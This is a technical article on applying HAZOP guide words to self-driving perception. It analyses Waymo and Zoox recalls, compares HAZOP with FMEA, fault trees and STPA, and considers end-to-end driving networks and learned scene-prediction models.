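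Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Because the mismatch persisted, the second Waymo car made the same error. The guide word "other than" describes the error in the predicted path, but "reverse" applied to the pickup's orientation would probably have been a better prompt, because it would lead analysts to consider a vehicle travelling backwards.

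The other crash happened in Las Vegas in April 2025. A car edged out of a driveway towards a Zoox robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The robotaxi had predicted that the car would keep going and planned its path accordingly. It braked hard but still hit the car (Carrier Management, 2025).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox calls this an "inaccurately confident prediction". It was reasonable to predict that the car *might* pull out, but the confidence was too high, so the guide word "more" has to be applied to confidence as a separate parameter. With a less confident prediction, the planner could have slowed down enough to handle either outcome. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. This may be partly because a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 from 30 mph.

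Waymo's collision with a utility pole needed an even more specific parameter. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit the wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to be true together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
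- The perception system had given it a low damage score.
- It was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

Waymo's filing doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car had detected the pole but underestimated that harm. The guide word "less" describes this error exactly, but only someone who knew that the software calculated such a score could have applied it. A general table shared between manufacturers would have no row for the score.

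A team could also have found this collision by applying "no" to the road edges in the map, a more obvious parameter. All four conditions were necessary, so correcting either the map or the score would have prevented the crash. Waymo corrected both, which was sensible because the map may be missing a road edge at other poles too.

The school-bus recall stemmed from a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

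The guide word "as well as" covers an obstruction that doesn't exist, but few teams would think of "is the car in someone's way?" as a parameter. Repeating the analysis after every change to the predictions would give them a better chance of finding the problem, because the old feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the update. In some cases the car may really have been in the way. The world model would then have been right, and the error would have been in the planner, since the car should have waited anyway. Waymo's remedy covers both cases by giving priority to waiting for the bus.

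The remedy may not have been enough. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says that Austin's school district reported at least five illegal passes after the update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The later violations may have causes other than the one in Waymo's filing. If they do, a guide word that matches the filing explains only part of the problem.

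Two other events from 2026 suggest parameters that a team should add. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies. The guide word "intermittent" describes the officer's presence in the world model, but the officer's instruction still applied while the officer was out of sight. If the parameter is the instruction in force, the best guide word is "before", because the car moved before the officer had released it. Molloy and McDermid dropped that guide word.

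The other missing parameter is visibility. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke before braking hard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke. A team that looks only for missed objects could easily overlook smoke, which is dangerous mainly because of what it hides. CV-HAZOP includes the transparency of the air as a parameter, so applying the guide word "less" to it leads directly to smoke.

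### When the world model is right

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was a planning error, because the planner had the information it needed and still took an unsafe action. Nothing in that account suggests an error in the world model.

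The guide word "no", applied to the command to stop, would describe the flood case, but a team that examined only the world model would miss it. Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

Some records are too vague to classify. Waymo cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in at least 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes these collisions to how its software detected the object or how it responded. If the software missed a thin chain, the guide word is "no". If it detected the chain but the car drove on, the case resembles the flood. The filing doesn't give the number of collisions of each kind.

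A Waymo car also struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation, contains no finding about perception, so the crash cannot yet be matched with a guide word.

### How much does a match prove?

Someone who has read that a pole had a low damage score can easily write "damage score, less". A team with ten parameters and ten guide words has 100 possible deviations to consider, and doesn't know in advance which one will lead to a recall. The guide words are also broad. Almost any wrong value is "other than" the right one, so anyone who can choose the parameter afterwards will nearly always find a match.

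A stricter test is whether the parameter was on a published list before the event. Missed pedestrians and the drivable area were in Molloy and McDermid's 2022 paper, which came out before the Zoox and Waymo events that those parameters describe. It is much harder to credit the method with the point of impact and the damage score, because those come from the recall reports.

Even a published row doesn't show that a team would have taken the deviation seriously or found the cause. To test this fairly, researchers could give several teams the design documents from before a recall, without telling them what happened. Half the teams would use guide words, and the researchers would count how many teams in each group found the error.

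The choice of events also affects the result, because most public records concern errors that caused a crash or that someone outside the company noticed. The closed-lane and school-bus recalls involved no collisions, but the cars broke rules where other people could see them. There is usually no public record when a pedestrian disappears from the world model for half a second while the car is in another lane.

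Companies and regulators can also disagree about which errors warrant a recall. In April 2024, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test vehicle whose software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard. Zoox's preliminary view was that this and a similar incident didn't amount to a defect, according to a chronology published by NHTSA. NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, and Zoox filed a recall in March 2025. The guide word "as well as" fits this error, since the software predicted a collision that wasn't going to happen, but the error might never have appeared in the recall records without NHTSA's investigation.

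The filings also contain little about causes. For six of the seven events in the table, the cause field is empty or marked "not reported", and for the Zoox scooter crash it mostly repeats the description of the defect. None of the seven filings mentions training images, labels or confidence thresholds. The filings can therefore help test prompts about the world model, but not the prompts in HILLS about data and training. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash is much longer, at 86 pages, but Koopman (2024) notes that the public version is redacted.

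## What does HAZOP miss, and do other methods find it?

A team can choose sensible parameters and still miss hazards because of the way HAZOP works. In slides from the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, Chambers (2025) points out that engineers designed HAZOP for conventional, deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Chambers also warns that AI brings new risks that such methods may not adequately address. The slides give the authors' views, not the regulator's policy.

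Nobody can list in advance all the images that will cause an error, and this is probably a bigger difficulty than whether the network is deterministic. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same image, but a car hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. A guide word can lead a team to consider "no lane marking", but it doesn't help them work out how often this happens or on which roads.

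Weli and Zee (2025), in *HAZOP Re-Examined*, discuss a related problem with sensors that process their own readings before sending them over a network. Some car cameras do this too, sending a list of objects instead of an image. A team that treats such a camera as a simple data source might write "camera fault" in the causes column and never examine the neural network inside it.

### Is it worth the work?

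A common complaint is that HAZOP takes a lot of work to find hazards any engineer could have named. The best numbers on this come from Guiochet's evaluation of HAZOP-UML on three robots. HAZOP-UML applies guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software design. The diagrams show the conditions for each task and the messages between the person and the robot. For each robot, one trained analyst examined the deviations, a colleague revised the work, and robotics and domain experts checked the resulting hazards and recommendations.

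| Robot | Deviations considered | Judged meaningful | Led to a recommendation | Hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS) | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Walking aid for frail patients (MIRAS) | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Factory robot that carries parts (SAPHARI) | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each analysis took less than half a person-month. If half a person-month is 80 hours, the analyst of the third robot spent less than two minutes on each deviation on average. An analyst can dismiss most combinations at a glance, and Guiochet concludes that the number of combinations never became unmanageable.

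Perception may be slower to analyse because it takes a calculation to decide whether a 10% error in distance matters. Pumfrey's aircraft team needed two days to analyse seven information flows. To keep the work manageable, Molloy and McDermid suggest that the team describe the system at a suitable level of detail and note when a guide word only repeats an earlier result, as "less" may do after "no".

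The walking aid example shows why a team should be careful about cutting repeats. One hazard, a fall caused by the robot, turned up 98 times, while another, the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, turned up once. The analyst could have skipped almost any of the 98 rows without losing anything, but nobody could have known beforehand which row would produce the other hazard. It is safer, then, to consider a combination briefly than to delete it before the meeting. The table of sensible combinations suggested earlier for perception could also leave out the one combination that reveals a hazard.

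The walking aid study is also some evidence against the complaint that HAZOP's findings are obvious. Before the HAZOP, a safety analyst and robotics experts held a workshop to list hazards (a preliminary hazard analysis). They found six hazards, and HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more, including a robot that shuts down during use, a patient who falls without an alarm, and frequent false alarms. None of these is surprising once written down, but the workshop participants missed them.

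This wasn't a fair comparison, however. Guiochet doesn't report how long the workshop took or whether the HAZOP analyst had seen its results. With more time, the workshop participants might have found some of the same hazards without guide words. The list of 16 also came from the HAZOP, so it doesn't include hazards that both methods missed. Guiochet says that HAZOP-UML doesn't find every hazard and that no single method can.

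### Would another team find the same hazards?

The three robot projects were about equally complex, according to Guiochet, but the analysts judged very different shares of the deviations to be meaningful: 45% for the first factory robot, 30% for the walking aid and 6% for the second factory robot. The analyst with the lowest share listed the most hazards, which suggests that a longer HAZOP table doesn't necessarily contain more hazards. But each analyst worked on a different robot, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the analyst and how much to the robot.

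Even the number of hazards depends partly on judgement. In the walking-aid study, a fall caused by the robot and a fall with another cause count as two hazards because they need different remedies. Another analyst might have written "the patient falls" and counted one. Guiochet reports that engineers learned the method in a few days, but that turning the finished tables into a good list of hazards takes a lot of expertise.

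A company could measure this dependence by having two teams analyse the same function separately. The overlap between their lists would also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B / hazards found by both

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different hazards, so they have probably missed about five.

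The real number of hazards is likely to be higher than the estimate. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Both teams will find the easy hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Two teams with the same training may also miss the same hazards. For example, two teams of camera engineers may both overlook the possibility that the driver has fallen asleep.

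Molloy and McDermid wrote in 2022 that they were trying their perception method on a small delivery robot in a university building to get initial feedback. A robot like that would suit a repeat analysis because two teams could study it cheaply. But we would learn little from it about motorway driving, where distances are longer and the vehicle has less time to correct an error.

### What happens when several things go wrong together?

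Each HAZOP row contains one deviation, but some crashes require several, for example when heavy spray blinds a camera and a lidar at once. Molloy and McDermid point out that failures in deployed systems interact in complex ways, and that their order can matter.

A HAZOP table with separate rows for camera failure and radar failure doesn't show how the order of the failures changes the hazard. Suppose a car slows to 30 km/h when its camera fails but keeps its speed when only its radar fails. If the camera fails first and then the radar, the car loses its last sensor at low speed. If the radar fails first, the car may still be doing 100 km/h when the camera fails. A team could look for such cases by taking each row whose remedy relies on a second sensor and asking what happens if that sensor has already failed.

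Operating modes cause a similar problem. A missing lane marking has different effects depending on whether the car is cruising, changing lanes, or handing control to the driver. Molloy and McDermid suggest adding a column for the mode. Repeating all 26 of their lane-centring rows for four modes would produce 104 rows, and splitting those into day, dusk and night would produce 312. It would be more practical to start with one row and split it only where the consequence or remedy changes.

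Guiochet acknowledges that the HAZOP-UML diagrams and tables leave out environmental conditions, although the amount of light could change both a deviation and its consequences. This omission matters more for a camera than for a robot's handlebar. The published lane-centring tables for cars distinguish between types of road but not between day and night, so a perception team would have to add lighting to the situation column.

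### One missing lane marking, four methods

Other methods start their analysis at a different point from HAZOP. To see what difference this makes, suppose a car's lane-centring system is steering it at 30 m/s around a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. The paint of the left lane marking has worn away, so the marking is missing from the world model.

| Method | Where the team starts | What it might write about the missing marking |
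| --- | --- | --- |
| HAZOP | A piece of information and a guide word | "Lane markings, less": the car may drift across traffic lanes |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A component and how it can fail | Lane-detection camera reports no left marking |
| Fault tree | The accident | The car leaves its lane because it steers wrongly and the driver doesn't correct it |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A command and when it would be unsafe | Lane centring doesn't steer back when the car is drifting |

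In **FMEA**, the team lists each component or function, the ways it can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. In a full analysis, the team also rates the severity of the effects, the likelihood of each cause and the chance of detecting the failure in time. FMEA works well for finding a loose camera cable, but worn paint is harder to find because the camera and the network both work as built.

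In an FMEA, engineers can also treat the steps that produced the network as components. For example, the people labelling the training images might mark only clear, unbroken lane lines, which would produce a network that fails to detect worn ones. Having a second labeller check a sample could catch this. HILLS examines such steps in a similar way, using guide words at its lifecycle level. Either way, someone has to trace the labelling error forward to its effect on a car on the road, because an FMEA normally examines one failure at a time.

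In a **fault tree**, the team works backwards from the accident, which makes combinations of failures easier to see. Suppose lane centring loses the marking in 1 bend in 1,000, and the driver fails to correct the car 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the car leaves its lane in 1 bend in 100,000. But low sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver. If half of the camera's failures happen in low sun, and the driver fails to correct the car 1 time in 5 in those conditions, the car leaves its lane in about 1 bend in 10,000.

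The tree only covers accidents that someone has already thought of, so a team may run a HAZOP first. Abbaspour and colleagues use a similar diagram, a cause tree, for the feature that offers hands-off driving on the wrong road. They trace this hazard back to a possible problem in what the network has learned. For each cause at the bottom of the tree, engineers can then define the situations to test and the result they need.

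**STPA.** Nancy Leveson at MIT developed this method, which treats safety as a problem of control. The team roughly does the following:

1. It defines the loss to prevent, such as a crash, and the hazards that could lead to it.
2. It draws the controllers, including the driver, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, it asks in which circumstances it would be dangerous to give the command, to withhold it, or to get its timing, duration or strength wrong.
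4. It looks for the causes of each unsafe command.

For the missing marking, one unsafe action is that lane centring doesn't steer the car back when it drifts. This can happen because the software calculates the wrong lane position without the left marking. A HAZOP would probably find this too.

But the designers may have anticipated missing markings and programmed lane centring to switch off when perception is inadequate. The car then goes straight on and reaches the edge of its lane after about 1.4 seconds, if it has 0.9 metres to spare. Becker and colleagues cite research in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, and other studies in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. The car would reach the edge before a driver who needs 10 seconds could respond, though a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds has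 some time to correct its path.

HAZOP is weaker here because it starts from the design intent. If the intent is "switch off when perception is inadequate", the guide words prompt the team to imagine a system that doesn't switch off, or does so at the wrong time. In STPA, the team also asks whether switching off is dangerous when the system does it as designed. An experienced HAZOP team might ask this anyway, but none of the guide words would lead them directly to the question.

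Molloy and McDermid considered STPA for perception and decided against it. They see its merit for whole vehicles, but think a model of information flows suits sensing better because sensing is information processing. In their experience, STPA also has limitations when the driver and the car share control, although an extended version can deal with those limitations.

HAZOP and STPA are much more alike when applied to sensor data. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins describes an STPA of adaptive cruise control that treats sending radar data as a control action. The radar may send no data, send a wrong speed, send the data too late, or stop sending too soon. A HAZOP team would find nearly the same deviations with the guide words "no", "more", "less", "late" and "intermittent". The choice of method therefore probably matters less for listing radar errors than for analysing the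 interaction between the car and its driver.

### What did the US lane-centring study find?

Becker and colleagues applied HAZOP, STPA and FMEA to the same generic lane-centring system between July 2015 and October 2016. The figure for causal factors comes from Hawkins, and the other figures come from Becker and colleagues.

| Method | Output | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAZOP | Malfunctions | 153 |
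| | Malfunctions that could lead to a hazard | 113 |
| | Vehicle-level hazards | 5 |
| STPA | Unsafe control actions | 48 |
| | Causal factors | More than 1,000 |
| | Vehicle-level hazards | 6 |
| FMEA | Failure modes | 53 |
| | Potential faults | 211 |

The table's counts of 1,000 and 153 aren't directly comparable, because malfunctions differ from causal factors. A malfunction might be "the system doesn't detect the left lane marking", while a causal factor is one of the many reasons a command could be unsafe. Becker and colleagues searched for those reasons only in the STPA, using 26 additional guide words, and used the HAZOP to identify vehicle-level hazards. They derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones from the STPA and the FMEA.

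The lists of hazards are easier to compare, and they were almost the same. STPA produced one extra hazard, in which neither the driver nor the car controls the steering. After discussion, the analysts decided it belonged under a hazard both methods had found, an improper transition of control between the driver and the system. So STPA didn't add to the final list of five hazards, but it described more precisely the situation in which lane centring switches off while the driver isn't paying attention.

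STPA also produces many combinations. For the command that adjusts the car's position in its lane, the analysts distinguished eight situations and nine ways the command could be unsafe, which makes 72 cells. They used an algorithm to merge overlapping cells, which left 11 unsafe control actions. Finding the causes of these actions takes more judgement. Hawkins calls this the most challenging step and says no systematic method exists for it, so STPA relies on expertise, as HAZOP does. That guidance is several years old, and practice may have improved since.

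The study's scope is a serious limitation for perception. Becker and colleagues excluded errors that don't result from faulty electronics, giving perception failures and poor lighting as examples. They did include lane detection, and all seven of their guide words produced a hazardous malfunction when applied to detecting the left marking. One of them, "locked function", would fit a lane position that stays frozen. Molloy and McDermid's list has no direct equivalent of this guide word. But the study didn't cover worn paint that a working camera fails to detect. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) later covered intended functionality separately, for a system that drives itself on highways under certain conditions.

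The study also wasn't a controlled trial, because the analysts used the methods for different purposes and then reconciled the results. Its counts of malfunctions and causes don't show how much time each method took. Neither this study nor the walking-aid comparison measured what share of perception hazards a HAZOP finds. To measure that, researchers need a system whose weaknesses they already know.

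Researchers could create a test system with known weaknesses by training a lane detector without any images of worn paint and adding several other weaknesses to the design. They would assign each team a method at random and give every team the design documents and the same number of hours. If HAZOP teams found an average of 12 out of 20 weaknesses and STPA teams found 14, the researchers could also check whether both methods found the same weaknesses. Two methods that each find 10 weaknesses, with none in common, would together find all 20, which is more useful than two methods that find the same 14.

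An easier first step would be to compare the HAZOP results with the unsafe control actions, both of which are in the appendices by Becker and colleagues. Someone could match each unsafe control action with the malfunctions that could cause it, then count the actions that have no match. This would show where the methods differ on faulty electronics, but not on perception.

Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to divide the work among several methods. A team can use HAZOP for the information that reaches the planner and STPA for the whole vehicle, particularly for handovers of control between the car and the driver. It can then draw fault trees for hazards that occur only when several failures coincide.

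### Can a language model help?

Much of the work in a HAZOP is repetitive, and ordinary software can already do some of it. Guiochet describes a prototype that generates HAZOP tables from the diagrams and collects the hazards and recommendations that the analyst enters. The analyst still has to work out what each deviation would do. A language model could also draft the deviations, causes and consequences.

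Anyone testing a model that drafts HAZOP rows would need at least two error rates. Suppose experts agree on 50 hazardous deviations for a function. The model drafts 120 rows, which cover 40 of those deviations, and 30 of the rows contain a mistake. It has missed 20% of the deviations, and 25% of its rows are wrong. Either figure alone would be misleading, because a model could miss very few deviations by writing thousands of rows that nobody has time to check.

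The mistakes may also be hard to notice, because a fluent draft could contain errors that read naturally, like the swapped consequences in Molloy and McDermid's emergency-braking table. A reviewer who catches 90% of the 30 wrong rows still misses three.

Swapped rows would therefore make a good test. Researchers could put them in a table and count how many the model finds and how many correct rows it wrongly flags. They should write a new table, because the existing one has been public since 2022 and may be in the model's training data.

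In a real study, the team should probably finish its discussion before looking at the model's suggestions. People who start from a long, plausible list may spend the meeting correcting it instead of thinking about what is missing. Researchers could test whether the model helps by comparing teams that use it with teams that spend the same extra time on another round of guide words.

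## Can the method be used when the driving system has no readable world model?

Molloy and McDermid's HAZOP examines what passes from Understand to Decide. Some newer driving systems, called end-to-end systems, have no such handover. They use a single network, trained as a whole, that takes in camera images and produces a short path or the next steering and acceleration commands. A team can still apply guide words to such a system, but it is much harder to tell a perception error from a planning error.

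### Why there is nothing to compare with ground truth

A tester can check each entry in a conventional system's world model. An end-to-end network instead spreads information about a pedestrian across thousands of numbers, none of them in metres, and shadows or parked cars may also affect the same numbers. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that these networks are hard to interpret because of their depth and non-linear decision boundaries.

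The network may not represent each pedestrian separately. If its training rewards only good driving, it might reduce a crowd at a crossing to a signal closer to "stop here". Even a perfect tool for reading the network would then reveal no list of individual pedestrians to check.

Tesla deliberately removed the interface between perception and planning. In his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the company's head of AI, calls this interface ill-defined and says it can lose critical information, such as how uncertain the perception is. He estimates that 30 seconds of input could amount to two billion tokens (small units of data), from which the network has to produce about two tokens, for steering and acceleration.

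The team also cannot apply the earlier test for a hazardous error, because nobody can read the estimated state. They can only judge whether the action was safe.

Some end-to-end systems are less opaque than this. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic systems, which are a single model, from modular ones, which keep parts such as perception and planning but train them together. A HAZOP is still possible at the boundary between two modules if people can read the data passed between them. Sometimes that data is an embedding, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training, and people can't read it directly.

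### Which cars work this way?

Tesla's system is the clearest example of one without a readable world model. According to Elluswamy, the network that drives its cars no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can prompt it for other outputs, including objects, traffic lights, an explanation in words, and 3D occupancy (which parts of the surrounding space are full). He describes these outputs as auxiliary to the control commands.

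Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) also lists Wayve and Waabi as end-to-end developers. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the company plans robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and passenger cars from 2027. Neither source makes clear whether Wayve's cars also produce a readable list of objects.

Waymo uses both embeddings and readable information. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange embeddings and are trained together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* slides (2026) show both objects and embeddings among the model's internal outputs.

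Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company argues that it is hard to understand how such systems reach decisions. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

NVIDIA says its system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same arrangement for an announced S-Class that is meant to support robotaxis.

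### What published hazard analyses do

None of the published hazard analyses found for end-to-end or vision-language driving systems uses HAZOP. Kou and colleagues extend STPA, the method that starts from unsafe commands, and apply it to a modular end-to-end system for motorways. They also treat decisions during development as commands, and nine of their 14 representative unsafe actions occur while developers are designing scenarios, preparing data or training the network.

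One of these is training that leaves the car poor at detecting small debris. They list as possible causes too few images of debris, poor labels and a network design that doesn't pick up small moving objects well. A team using the guide words in HILLS would probably find much the same causes.

Kou and colleagues rate HAZOP "weak" for learning-based systems and their own method "strong", but they report no experiment comparing the two. They argue partly that HAZOP assumes a component has failed, but the perception version doesn't make this assumption. Their method also requires a system with separate modules, and their study excludes monolithic networks.

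Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, analyse SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator using a camera, accepts instructions in words and can comment on its driving. They use the hazard analysis and risk assessment from ISO 26262, and mention HAZOP only as an alternative. Their main concern is dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone is behind the car.

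The analysis of SimLingo covers the handling of camera data with a single function, processing the information properly. This is too broad to prompt an analyst to consider a missed pedestrian. Guide words work well for the instruction given to the car, however, because it is a readable input. For example, applying the guide word "late" shows that the car might obey an instruction to overtake after the gap has closed.

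The three approaches below are therefore suggestions with invented examples, and not an established form of HAZOP.

### Applying guide words to the planned path

A path is readable even if nothing before it is, because it consists of positions and times. For whole vehicles, Molloy and McDermid suggest three simple prompts that resemble SHARD's: omission, commission and incorrect. The longer list of guide words gives a team more to work with:

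| Part of the path | Guide word | Deviation | Causes that the path doesn't distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | No | The car keeps its speed towards a pedestrian | The network missed the pedestrian, expected them to wait, or learned from drivers who didn't give way |
| Braking | As well as | The car stops on a clear road | A shadow looked like an obstacle, or drivers in the training data often stopped there |
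| Speed | More | The car enters a bend too fast | The bend looked gentler than it is, or the drivers took bends fast |
| Sideways position | Intermittent | The path alternates between passing a cyclist and staying behind | The cyclist's speed was unclear, or both plans seemed equally good |

Engineers can narrow down the causes in the first row by removing the pedestrian from the recorded images and running the network again. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian had no effect on the network's output. If the planned speed rises from 45 to 50 km/h, the pedestrian had a small effect, but the team still can't tell whether the network placed the pedestrian too far away or gave them too little weight.

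A path can also be safe for the wrong reason. Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian only because the vehicle ahead has stopped. The team finds no deviation, but the network might drive on without a vehicle ahead. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) shows that several leading designs of the time had learned shortcuts, so each scenario is worth repeating without cues like the stopped vehicle.

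Jaeger also describes a problem with waypoints, the future positions that many of these networks produce. The network outputs only one set of positions, even when there may be two reasonable speeds. For example, suppose a car approaches an amber light at 15 m/s with the stop line 25 metres ahead. It could keep its speed and travel 30 metres in two seconds, or brake at 5 m/s², travel 20 metres in that time and stop after 22.5 metres. If the network instead predicts 25 metres, halfway between the two, the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and crosses the line at 10 m/s. A team would record this as "less" braking, although the cause is a blend of two good plans. Jaeger notes that such blending can sometimes help.

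### Applying guide words to auxiliary outputs

If the network can also produce a list of objects, a team could fill in a HAZOP table in the usual way, but the list may not reflect the information the network uses to choose the path. In many designs, the list and the path come from separate branches that follow shared layers, and either branch can fail on its own. The list might include a pedestrian the path does not account for, or omit one the car brakes for.

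The two outputs are usually related. *NEAT* (2021) explains that training a network to predict a labelled top-down view of the scene adds structure in space and time to its internal representation. Elluswamy says that auxiliary outputs can help the network choose the right commands and that they give some safety guarantees. But training on an auxiliary task can improve the shared layers even if the path doesn't depend on that task's output, and he describes no experiment that tests whether it does.

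Suppose testers collect 200 scenes in which the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The pedestrian is missing from the object list in 120 of them and present in the other 80. HAZOP rows about missed pedestrians can't explain the 80 failures. They may not explain the other 120 either, because darkness could have separately affected the branch that outputs the object list and the branch that controls the car.

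As a stronger test, engineers could look for the numbers inside the network that make the pedestrian appear in the list, change them until the pedestrian disappears from it, and see whether the path changes too. If it doesn't, the list and the path rely at least partly on different information, and the list is a poor guide to the causes of unsafe paths.

The answer may depend on the system's design. Waymo's research model EMMA maps camera data directly to paths, objects and road elements, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. EMMA's object list is therefore an output alongside the path. In the driving model that Waymo describes, the path generator uses the perception outputs, so an error in the object list could affect the path directly. The generator also receives embeddings, which could make up for a missing object or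 introduce errors of their own. Deleting a pedestrian from the list while leaving the embeddings unchanged would show how much the path depends on the list.

Explanations in words need the same caution. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that vision-language-action models may invent objects (guide word "as well as") or fail to detect pedestrians ("no"). A model could also produce the sentence "slowing for a pedestrian" together with a path that doesn't slow down. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), the main challenge is reliably turning a description of a scene into safe action. The team should therefore apply guide words both to the explanation and to its agreement with the path.

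### Using a separate perception system as a check

The third option is to add a second, conventional system to the car instead of interpreting the end-to-end network. This system builds its own world model and rejects any path from the network that would hit something. A team can analyse this world model with all ten guide words, and the safety requirements then apply to the second system. For instance, if that system fails to detect a pedestrian, it may approve a path that hits them.

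The check blocks the effects of errors in the main network but doesn't reveal their causes. It can also reject safe paths. Suppose the network proposes a million paths, of which 100 are unsafe, and the check rejects 99% of the unsafe paths and 0.1% of the safe ones. It then rejects 99 unsafe paths and about 1,000 safe ones. If each rejection leads to hard braking, the team has to examine rejection as a parameter, using the guide words "as well as" for a needless rejection and "late" for one that comes when no safe path is left.

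A strict check could also prevent sensible driving. Elluswamy describes a Tesla that moved into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A conventional system with a simple rule against entering that lane would have rejected the maneuver.

Waymo describes its version as an independent, AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Checking a limit on sideways acceleration requires little information about the scene, but checking for collisions requires the positions of everything around the car. Waymo says the objects from its main model make safety checks possible while the car is driving. If the layer relied only on those objects, it would not check for a collision with a pedestrian the main model had missed. Waymo doesn't explain in either post whether the layer has its own perception, so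 a HAZOP team should ask.

A check can also look for broader signs of danger by comparing images with written descriptions of hazards, as in an experiment reported in *Vision and Language*. Specific categories caused fewer false alarms than the single word "hazard", and the method worked best when the hazard changed the whole scene, as poor visibility does. It might be useful for fog or smoke, but a small pedestrian at the edge of the image would probably be harder to detect.

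### Networks that predict the scene

Many of these experiments need altered scenes, which developers increasingly generate with a learned predictive world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. Developers often call this network a "world model", but the term also means the car's current estimate of its surroundings, so the two are easy to confuse. Kou and colleagues use the term for both in the same paper.

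Elluswamy describes a neural network that generates video for all eight of a Tesla's cameras in response to the car's actions. Tesla uses it to replay old problems with newer software, and can make a vehicle cut across the car's path while the rest of the scene stays the same. Waymo's network (2026) generates both camera and lidar data, and in one example it starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way driver. In principle, a car could also use such a network while driving to predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best.

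Guide words fit these predictions well because the generated scenes contain things a person can recognise:

| Guide word | Wrong prediction | Effect in a test | Effect if the car plans with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | A cyclist rides behind a van and never comes out | The car passes too easily | The car moves into the cyclist's way |
| As well as | One pedestrian becomes two | Engineers try to fix a fault that doesn't exist | The car brakes for nobody |
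| Reverse | An approaching car drives away | A dangerous turn looks safe | The car turns across its path |
| Late | A pedestrian steps out a second too late | The car has already gone by | The car brakes too late |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres in a second. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out 12 metres in front of the car in reality, but steps out one second later in the generated scene. By then the front of the car has already passed the pedestrian, so the test records a safe drive.

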